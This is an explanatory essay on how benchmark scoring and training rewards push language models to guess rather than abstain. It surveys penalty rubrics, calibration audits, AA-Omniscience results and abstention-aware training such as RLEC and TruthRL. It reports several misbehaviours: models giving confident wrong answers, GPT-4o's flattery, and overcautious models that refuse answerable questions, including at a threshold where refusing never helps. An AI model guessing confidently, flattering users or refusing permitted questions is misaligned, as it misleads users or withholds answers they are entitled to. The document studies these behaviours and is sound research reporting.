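Other researchers have asked whether the training that produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, makes them hallucinate more. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of released models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, on three benchmarks. The reasoning models had higher hallucination rates on all three.

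This is hard to attribute to binary rewards. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. The paired models may also differ in other ways. On HaluEval, one of the three benchmarks, the model has to choose which of two answers is factually correct, so a higher hallucination score there means more mistakes but doesn't show whether the model is less willing to abstain. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 didn't, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

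Li and Ng also analyse how a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else affects training. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, about 99 in 100 responses receive no reward, and the occasional correct one causes a large, erratic update. Relative to its average size, the update is about ten times as noisy as when the chance is 50%. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every response receives 0 and the reward does not change the model's behaviour, which explains how a confident error can persist through training. A model that always abstained would not change either, for the same reason. The reward favours guessing over abstaining because guesses are sometimes correct, so it has this effect only if the model produces some correct guesses during training.

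*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests a rival explanation using tool hallucination, in which a model makes unwarranted calls to external tools. It compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the same data, reward and settings. One had to reason before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. Hallucination rose only moderately in the version that called tools directly and much more in the version that reasoned first. Since the reward was the same, it can't explain the difference, although reinforcement learning may still account for the moderate rise.

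The direction of the effect also varies between studies. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports work by Yao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuning on examples alone both tended to increase hallucinations, but training that combined the two could reduce them. The Decoder says that reasoning generally lowered hallucination rates on HalluHard, but that more reasoning didn't necessarily help, because longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

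Together, these studies support the claim that rewards giving no credit for abstention can remove refusals that a model had before training. They don't show that public benchmarks led developers to choose such rewards. Developers would have had a reason to use binary rewards even without leaderboards, because checking a final answer is easy and works well for mathematics and code.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

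If people prefer confident answers, models could learn to guess however benchmarks are scored. Developers often train models on human ratings of their responses, and Duke University Libraries argues that this teaches models to sound agreeable and can make them overconfident. Its main example is GPT-4o, whose excessive flattery OpenAI had to tone down. This is weak evidence about how raters treat "I don't know", because flattery is different from guessing at a fact.

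Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint that training on human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably recognize many of those. Raters who don't look up an invented date are less likely to notice that it's wrong, and may well prefer it to an abstention. In that case, human ratings would reward guessing too, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove that incentive.

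Wei Xing raises a commercial objection in an article for The Conversation, which Live Science republished as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argues that users want confident answers to any question and that a model needs more computation to estimate its uncertainty than to guess. Cheaper hardware would lower the price of both, but estimating uncertainty would still take more computation. On this view, companies have reasons to keep their models guessing even if every leaderboard changes its scoring.

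OpenAI's post partly answers the point about computation by saying that calibration takes much less of it than accuracy. Its example is a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in the language. This shows that a model needn't be large to abstain well. But Xing's comparison is with an unchecked guess, and some checks take more computation than that. In the *Nature* paper's consistency check, the model generates two answers and then compares them, which takes three calls instead of one. Training might avoid much of this extra computation. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions without a separate check, although it does reason before answering.

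It is harder to say whether users would leave. Someone who asks a chatbot for trivia may prefer a guess, while someone who has to verify every claim in a long report may not. Storchan points out that people can't keep up with checking as models take on longer tasks with more factual claims, which should make abstention more valuable in those tasks. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, warns in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything wouldn't be very useful. Her objection is about how much to reward abstaining, and it applies to any scheme that sets the threshold for answering too high.

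Better incentives can help only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. The preprint gives some reason for optimism by citing research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were correct, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were also far from random. But when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 in the questions, all four leading models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

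## Stating the penalty in the question

An examiner can deduct points for errors without telling the test-taker. Kalai and colleagues note that penalties for language models have traditionally worked this way, with the examiner applying them after the model has answered. The model can't adapt its answers to a penalty it doesn't know about. Each model therefore has one fixed trade-off between errors and abstentions, and the examiner's choice of penalty determines which model's trade-off scores highest.

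Of the two invented models in the 20-question test, Model A (10 right, 10 wrong) scores 10 without a penalty and 0 with a penalty of 1 point per error. Model B (9 right, 3 wrong, 8 abstentions) scores 9 and 6. A developer who expects scoring by plain accuracy should release A, while one who expects a penalty of more than a seventh of a point should release B. If each question states the penalty, a third model could give A's answers when there is no penalty and B's answers when each error loses a point. It would score 10 and 6, matching the better model in both cases.

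Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. For a penalty of 1, their sample wording is "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by advice to abstain if the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. Without a penalty, it is "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". Both versions state whether to guess or abstain when unsure, so the model only has to judge whether its answer is likely enough to be correct and doesn't have to calculate the threshold t = λ/(1+λ) from the penalty λ.

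A sentence like this can be added to almost any existing question, so Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric versions of the main benchmarks. They focus on these because tests made specifically for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards. An open rubric also separates what a model knows from how cautious it is by default, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini.

### Behavioral calibration and how to audit it

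A model is behaviorally calibrated if it answers when q is above the stated threshold and abstains when q is below it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Kalai and colleagues' preprint with formalizing the idea. The model doesn't have to report a percentage, because an examiner can ask the same questions at several thresholds and see which ones it answers.

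Wu and colleagues set four requirements:

1. A single model should adapt to any threshold without retraining.
2. At a threshold of 0, it should be at least as accurate as the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Its error rate should fall as the threshold rises, ideally reaching zero as the threshold approaches 1.
4. At every threshold t, the share of its answers that are correct should be above t. Among the questions it declines, the share that it would get right if it had to answer should be below t.

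Suppose an examiner asks a model 100 questions at a threshold of 75%, and the model answers 60 and declines 40. The model is overconfident if 45 or fewer of its 60 answers are right. The examiner can then ask the other 40 questions again with a threshold of 0. The model was too cautious if 30 or more of those answers are right.

Fourth, an audit should report scores as well as the accuracy of the answers, because average accuracy can hide bad decisions. In the earlier example with five questions, whose chances of a correct answer ran from 0.95 down to 0.1, a model that answered all five would be right 57% of the time on average. It would pass at a threshold of 50%, although it should have declined two of the questions, and the second test would have no declined questions to examine. The mistake does show up in the score. At a penalty of 1, answering everything earns an expected total of 0.7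 points, compared with 1.7 for the best policy.

Wu and colleagues ran such an audit on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence figure, and counted the answer as declined if the figure was below the threshold. For the leading commercial models, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose slowly as the threshold increased and fell short of the strictest thresholds. This is evidence of overconfidence, but the researchers applied the threshold themselves, so it doesn't show how a model behaves when the question states one.

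### The four-model case study

Kalai and colleagues did state the threshold in their *Nature* paper. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check mentioned earlier, which reduces hallucinations. With the check, the model gives the first of its two answers if it judges that they agree, and otherwise says "I don't know". The baseline was the average result of the same two responses without the check.

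They first asked the questions with no rubric. Then they added one that offered a credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. Performance seemed similar in a smaller trial that described penalties instead of credits. The table gives the average score per question on the penalty scale, where an abstention scores 0.

| Model | Method | Not stated, λ = 0 | Not stated, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
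|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Baseline | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | With check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | With check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | Baseline | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | With check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Baseline | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
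| Claude Opus 4.5 | With check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check removes between a third and two thirds of each model's errors, cutting the rate from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

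The second column shows that a penalty of 1 reverses this even when the question doesn't mention it. By the table's rounded figures, an unstated penalty of a little over half a point would make the check worthwhile for all four models. So the penalty alone can give developers a reason to adopt the check. Stating the penalty matters most when it is zero, because a model given that information has no reason to abstain. For that case, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two responses, which raised accuracy by one or two points. They found that the mitigation beats the baseline at every stated penalty, including zero, but this result covers two different procedures. Switching between them is reasonable, but it is only possible if the model is given the scoring rule in advance.

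Stating the rubric also helped the models when they ran without the check. At a penalty of 1, the baseline score rose by 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Grok 4. With no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% to 46% correct. It had declined to answer about a third of the questions without a rubric, so it had the most to gain from an instruction to guess.

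Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But without the check, all four models still abstained too little, so they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. All four models therefore fail the first part of Wu and colleagues' fourth requirement at both thresholds. The check improved their scores at these penalties too.

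Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't tune the models or equalize their costs, so the study isn't a fair contest between the four companies. It also isn't entirely clear which OpenAI model they used. The article lists GPT-5, but the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2, although both give the same total cost of $2,778.56.

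The more important limit is that Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models. Their results show that open rubrics would favour one particular method on one set of short factual questions, and that existing models adjust somewhat to the stated stakes. We can't tell from this whether optimizing models for open rubrics would make them hallucinate less in ordinary use. A model might learn to be careful only when it sees scoring instructions, which real prompts rarely include. Because an open rubric states the penalty, the model also doesn't have to judge how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues note that closed-rubric tests, with suitable scores for each context, could measure whether a model can make that judgment itself.

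### Do other models respond to stated stakes?

The case study suggests that stating the payoffs could be useful outside tests, since a company could add them to the prompts of a model it can't retrain. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this kind of intervention on factual questions with checkable answers. The model is unchanged and is asked to report its confidence, and its prompt combines payoffs for answering and abstaining with norms of humility and truthfulness. An appeal to humility could increase abstention at any penalty, so a researcher would have to vary the payoffs while keeping the norms fixed to find out whether a model responds to the payoffs themselves.

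Small models may ignore a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, with a target accuracy in the prompt. One version was trained with a binary reward and another with TruthRL's reward, which has a fixed penalty of 1. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rates of these two versions and the accuracy of their answers stayed nearly the same.

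This isn't surprising, because neither reward depended on the target, so the models weren't trained to use it. The four models in the *Nature* study did respond to the rubric. They are far more capable and have had much more post-training, and either could explain the difference.

### Training with a threshold in every prompt

If models don't use the threshold well, developers could train them to do so by putting a different threshold in each training prompt and scoring the response with the matching penalty. Wu and colleagues tried this and called it Explicit Risk Thresholding. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and told the model to answer "only if you are > t confident". A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1−t).

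On problems from the 2024 AIME, the trained model refused about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It made fewer errors as training went on, but mainly because it refused more at every threshold. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where refusing can never help, and its accuracy there often fell below that of a model trained with a binary reward. It thus failed all four requirements that Wu and colleagues had set. They blamed the random thresholds for making the optimization too noisy, and instead trained the model to report a numerical confidence that a separate rule compares with the threshold.

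According to He and colleagues, another paper argues that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. They disagree, and attribute the failure to the training method. After GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, it usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Suppose half of the responses to a question abstain and the other half are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 0 and −1, which become advantages of +1 and −1. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards are 0 and −9, but the division produces the same advantages, so the larger penalty has no effect.

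The size of the penalty also has no effect on the advantages in any group with only two different rewards. It can affect them only if the group contains a correct answer, an error and an abstention. He and colleagues found that groups with all three were rare and became rarer during training. Groups in which every response earned the same reward, which provide no training signal, came to dominate.

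Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), still subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the example the advantages are ±0.5 at a threshold of 50% and ±4.5 at 90%. This brings back the penalty, but prompts with high thresholds now produce much larger updates than the rest, which can make training unstable and drown out what the model learns from low thresholds.

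To limit this, He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9 at the start of training, while at the end a correct answer earns 0.1 and an error loses 0.9. The penalty stays nine times the reward, so the best policy is still to answer only when confidence is above 90%. The large early penalties help the model learn to tell the thresholds apart, and the smaller later ones keep the updates stable.

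He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several facts. One prompt in ten had a threshold of 0, and the rest had thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 90%. This time the smaller model did abstain more as the threshold rose. Across eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of the questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the 90% target.

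This training had little effect on accuracy. At a threshold of 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all the questions right, compared with 58.2% after training with a binary reward. The larger model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%.

When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model's abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again. This supports their diagnosis, but the size of the rewards also mattered. With b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds even without the division. With b fixed at 0, it learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training.

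The choice of b made little difference to the three summary measures on the test benchmarks: accuracy at a threshold of 0, the average shortfall from the targets, and an average score that accounts for abstentions. A model that hardly reacts to the threshold can apparently do about as well on these measures as one that adjusts to it, so an audit also has to directly compare the model's behaviour at different thresholds.

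The larger model's results vary widely by subject. In the table, the shortfall is how far the accuracy of the model's answers falls below the target t, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. It counts as zero for any target the model exceeds. The score is the average over all questions and targets, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention.

| Benchmark | Shortfall, binary reward | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, binary reward | Score, RLEC |
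|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.221 | 0.000 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.108 | 0.072 | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge in many fields) | 0.265 | 0.209 | −0.198 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 0.372 | 0.368 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

RLEC works best on mathematics, which made up half of its training data. On AIME problems, He and colleagues tested targets one percentage point apart, up to 95%, beyond the range used in training. As the target rose, the model abstained steadily more often, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of correct ones. At low targets, the model withheld many wrong answers and almost no correct ones.

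On SimpleQA Verified, by contrast, RLEC hardly reduced the shortfall. The figures imply that only about 9% of the larger model's answers were right, averaged over the targets above zero, compared with 8% when it had to answer every question. It scored better than the model trained with a binary reward because it declined more often, but it was barely better at choosing which questions to decline. Its score was still below the 0 it would have received for declining everything. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room for a confidence target to separate the questions a model can answer from the rest. Missing knowledge explains the low accuracy, but a model that recognized the gap would have declined nearly all of these questions at a target of 90%.

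## Leaderboards that subtract points for wrong answers

A leaderboard can penalize errors without new questions by changing how it totals the results. SimpleQA does this mildly. Wei and colleagues reported both plain accuracy and an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions asked plus the number answered. In the 20-question test, model A (10 right, 10 wrong) gets 20/40 = 0.50 and model B (9 right, 3 wrong, 8 abstentions) gets 18/32 = 0.56, so B now ranks first.

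The F-score's abstention threshold depends on the model's current score. Answering one more question raises the F-score, on average, if the answer's chance of being correct is more than half the current F-score. The threshold is therefore lowest for the models that do worst, and it never exceeds 50%. Model B should guess whenever its chance of being correct is above 28%, while a model with an F-score of 0.2 should guess whenever its chance is above 10%.

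A fixed penalty avoids this. CRAG, a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, scores truthfulness by giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the same values, building on a suggestion by Wei and colleagues. In both, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

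Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, built a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has a short, exact answer, which the model must give from memory.

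The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so it falls short of an open rubric. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 70% sure follows the instruction but loses points.

A second model grades each response in one of four ways. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is

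100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model can get 0 either by giving equal numbers of right and wrong answers or by declining every question.

### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

The usual hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues instead divide the wrong answers by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which includes its abstentions and partial answers. Here are two more invented models, on a test of 100 questions:

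| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 50% | 25% |
| Net score (λ = 1) | 70 | 25 |

Model C has the lower hallucination rate by the first definition and model D by the second. Users can estimate from the first rate how often to expect a false answer to questions like these. The second is closer to a measure of bluffing, because it includes only questions the model didn't answer correctly.

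However, the second measure still depends on what the model knows. If model C learned the answers to five of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67% with no new errors. The measure also judges answers in hindsight. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes it as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. But a model that answered 100 questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, would get about ten wrong and have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering was the best choice every time.

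A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, either. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Results since the launch

In the first results, published in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four positive scores among 40 models, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first at 13.

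The next table compares two pairs of models with similar accuracy. The first pair comes from the launch paper and the second from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results of March 2026. Some figures, including all the shares of wrong answers, are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong ÷ not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
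| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 90% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly fewer questions right than its predecessor, but its error rate was about 18 percentage points lower, so its net score was double. An accuracy leaderboard would have ranked it just behind the older model.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Its net score is therefore about 20, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

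By August 2026, the best net score on the original questions had risen from 4.8 to 43, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Most of the gain came from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly at the launch, while Fable 5 answered 65% correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Fable 5's hallucination rate by Jackson and colleagues' definition was higher, at about 63% compared with 49%, because the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes abstentions, fell faster than the number answered incorrectly.

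In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1 (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026), which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version drops questions that had become too easy and the 600 that had been public, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on it, so the results aren't comparable with earlier ones.

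In early November, Artificial Analysis had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. Newer models may have changed the order since. Later that month, thezvi discussed GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

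The published summary of these results lists only the leaders, so we can't tell from it how many models still score below zero. Even an exact count would be hard to compare with the 2025 count, because harder questions can push an unchanged model's score below zero.

News reports have already mixed up the measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate because it had the top net score, although Argon had a lower hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave Carbon a rate far below the 11% that Artificial Analysis reports. Voss may have used the share of all questions answered wrong, which the published scores imply was about 4.5% for Carbon, or may have reported Argon's rate by mistake.

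### What a penalty of 1 rewards

At λ = 1, a model that gave 100 answers, each with a 51% chance of being right, would on average make 49 errors and still gain two points. That error rate may be acceptable in a quiz, but it would be disastrous for someone collecting legal citations.

A different penalty can also change which model comes first. Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly, compared with Fable 5.1's 68%, but Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong. If neither model changed its answers, their scores at other penalties would be roughly as follows:

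| Penalty λ | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily spot and discard a wrong answer. Carbon is better when errors do serious harm, and its lead grows quickly as the penalty rises. The comparison is a little unfair to both models, since either might abstain more if the question stated a penalty of 9.

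Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, because a model could come fourth by refusing every question, which they consider a limitation. But this ranking follows from making the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the credit for a correct one. By that measure, most of the models they tested did more harm than good on these questions. Halving the penalty would put more of them above zero, but it would also reward answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. If the concern is that a model that never answers is useless, reporting coverage beside the score would be simpler. Even the most cautious of the 36 models attempted 42% of the questions.

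The scores are also a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to be difficult. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. In the launch results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a company that needs a model for one field should look at the results for that field.

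### Have other benchmarks followed?

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has partly done this in its Intelligence Index, a widely reported ranking that combines several benchmarks. According to *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience and dropped three tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten that Kalai and colleagues surveyed.

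AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, instead of using the net score. As a result, a model's score can fall when the model learns more answers. Model C, with 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions, would earn 8 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate, a total of 10.5. If it learned the answers to five of the questions it had declined, it would earn 8.5 and about 1.7, a total of about 10.2, even though its net score would rise from 70 to 75.

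Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis prompts models for a confidence score but ranks them by accuracy alone, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer.

Some of the company's other tests treat errors differently. In its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which has models produce legal documents, a task scores zero if the work contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This gives a model that could otherwise do the task much less incentive to invent a case. But submitting nothing presumably scores zero too, so a model that is likely to fail still gains nothing by saying so. The company's Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

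Developers have some reason to care about these results because they cite them in their announcements. thezvi lists the Intelligence Index and the Harvey test among the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a 5% share of a composite score is a weak incentive to abstain, and readers can't tell from the total how a model handled uncertainty.

Separate figures for correct, wrong and declined answers would be more informative, and OpenAI published them in 2025 when it compared gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reports a different kind of factuality result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, based on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI says these conversations aren't representative of ordinary use. GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, and factual errors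 in its responses fell by 3%. A model could achieve both improvements by knowing more or by leaving out claims it was unsure of, and these two figures don't show which GPT-5.5 did.

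## Training with separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors

Developers can change when a model abstains by using a leaderboard's three scores, for correct answers, abstentions and errors, as training rewards. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) tried this in *Learning When Not to Answer*. They trained a small neural network to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and other things. If the graph has no link between France and its capital, the program might follow links from France to Macron, its president, and then to Paris, where he lives.

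Earlier programs of this kind earned 1 point for ending at the right place and 0 otherwise, so they always answered. But in one dataset, a sample of the knowledge graph behind Amazon's Alexa, the program could not reach the answer to 15.6% of the questions within the steps allowed. Godin and colleagues therefore added a "no answer" option. Rewarding it as much as a correct answer taught the program to choose it every time, so they settled on 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one.

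On a public dataset, the program then declined 42% of the questions. The share of all questions it got right fell only from 24.8% to 23.5%, while its selective accuracy rose from 25% to 40%. On the Alexa data, it declined 60% of the questions, and its selective accuracy rose from 17% to 39%.

On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, the error penalty λ was only 0.01, so the abstention threshold was about 1%. Declining 42% of the questions was less overcautious than it looks for that threshold, because the program had little chance of answering most of them correctly. If the two versions of the program otherwise gave the same answers, the original got only about 3% of the declined questions right.

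With a smaller reward for correct answers, the program clearly declined too much. At 1.25 points the threshold is about 7%, but the program answered only about a fifth of the questions, and half of those answers were right. By the same reasoning, the original program got about 18% of the declined questions right. At 0.625 points, with a threshold of 14%, the program answered almost no questions. This is probably because an untrained program wanders through the graph and is nearly always wrong, so it learns that declining earns more reward than answering before it learns to find answers.

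### How TruthRL trains a language model

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues (not the Wei who is first author of the SimpleQA paper), trains language models using GRPO with a small KL penalty. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. In half of the experiments, the prompt also includes retrieved documents that may help. A second language model grades the responses. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

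When Wei and colleagues replaced the grader with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and, judging by the published scores, got almost none right. A strict rule probably rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so answering is rewarded less often than it should be. This pushes the model towards abstaining, as a larger penalty for errors would.

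For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained another version with a binary reward, which gave −1 to both errors and abstentions. They trained both versions on questions from CRAG and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. NaturalQuestions mostly has questions that need a single fact, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue have questions that need several facts combined. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents.

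The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with retrieval. The net score uses a penalty of 1, as on AA-Omniscience.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% | 1.4 |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 48% | −3.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% | 15.2 |
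| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% | 37.2 |

Training with the three-way reward cut the model's errors by more than half and raised its accuracy by 8 points. The gain in accuracy seems to come mainly from better use of retrieved documents. Without retrieval, Llama's errors on CRAG also fell, from 44.5% to 16.3%, but its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 38.7%.

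The binary version is the better comparison for judging the reward, because both versions had the same kind of training. It almost never abstained, and its share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 20 points higher. If the two versions otherwise gave the same answers, the binary one was right on only about 15% of the questions that the other declined to answer. That is far below the 50% threshold, so abstaining on those questions was better on average than answering them.

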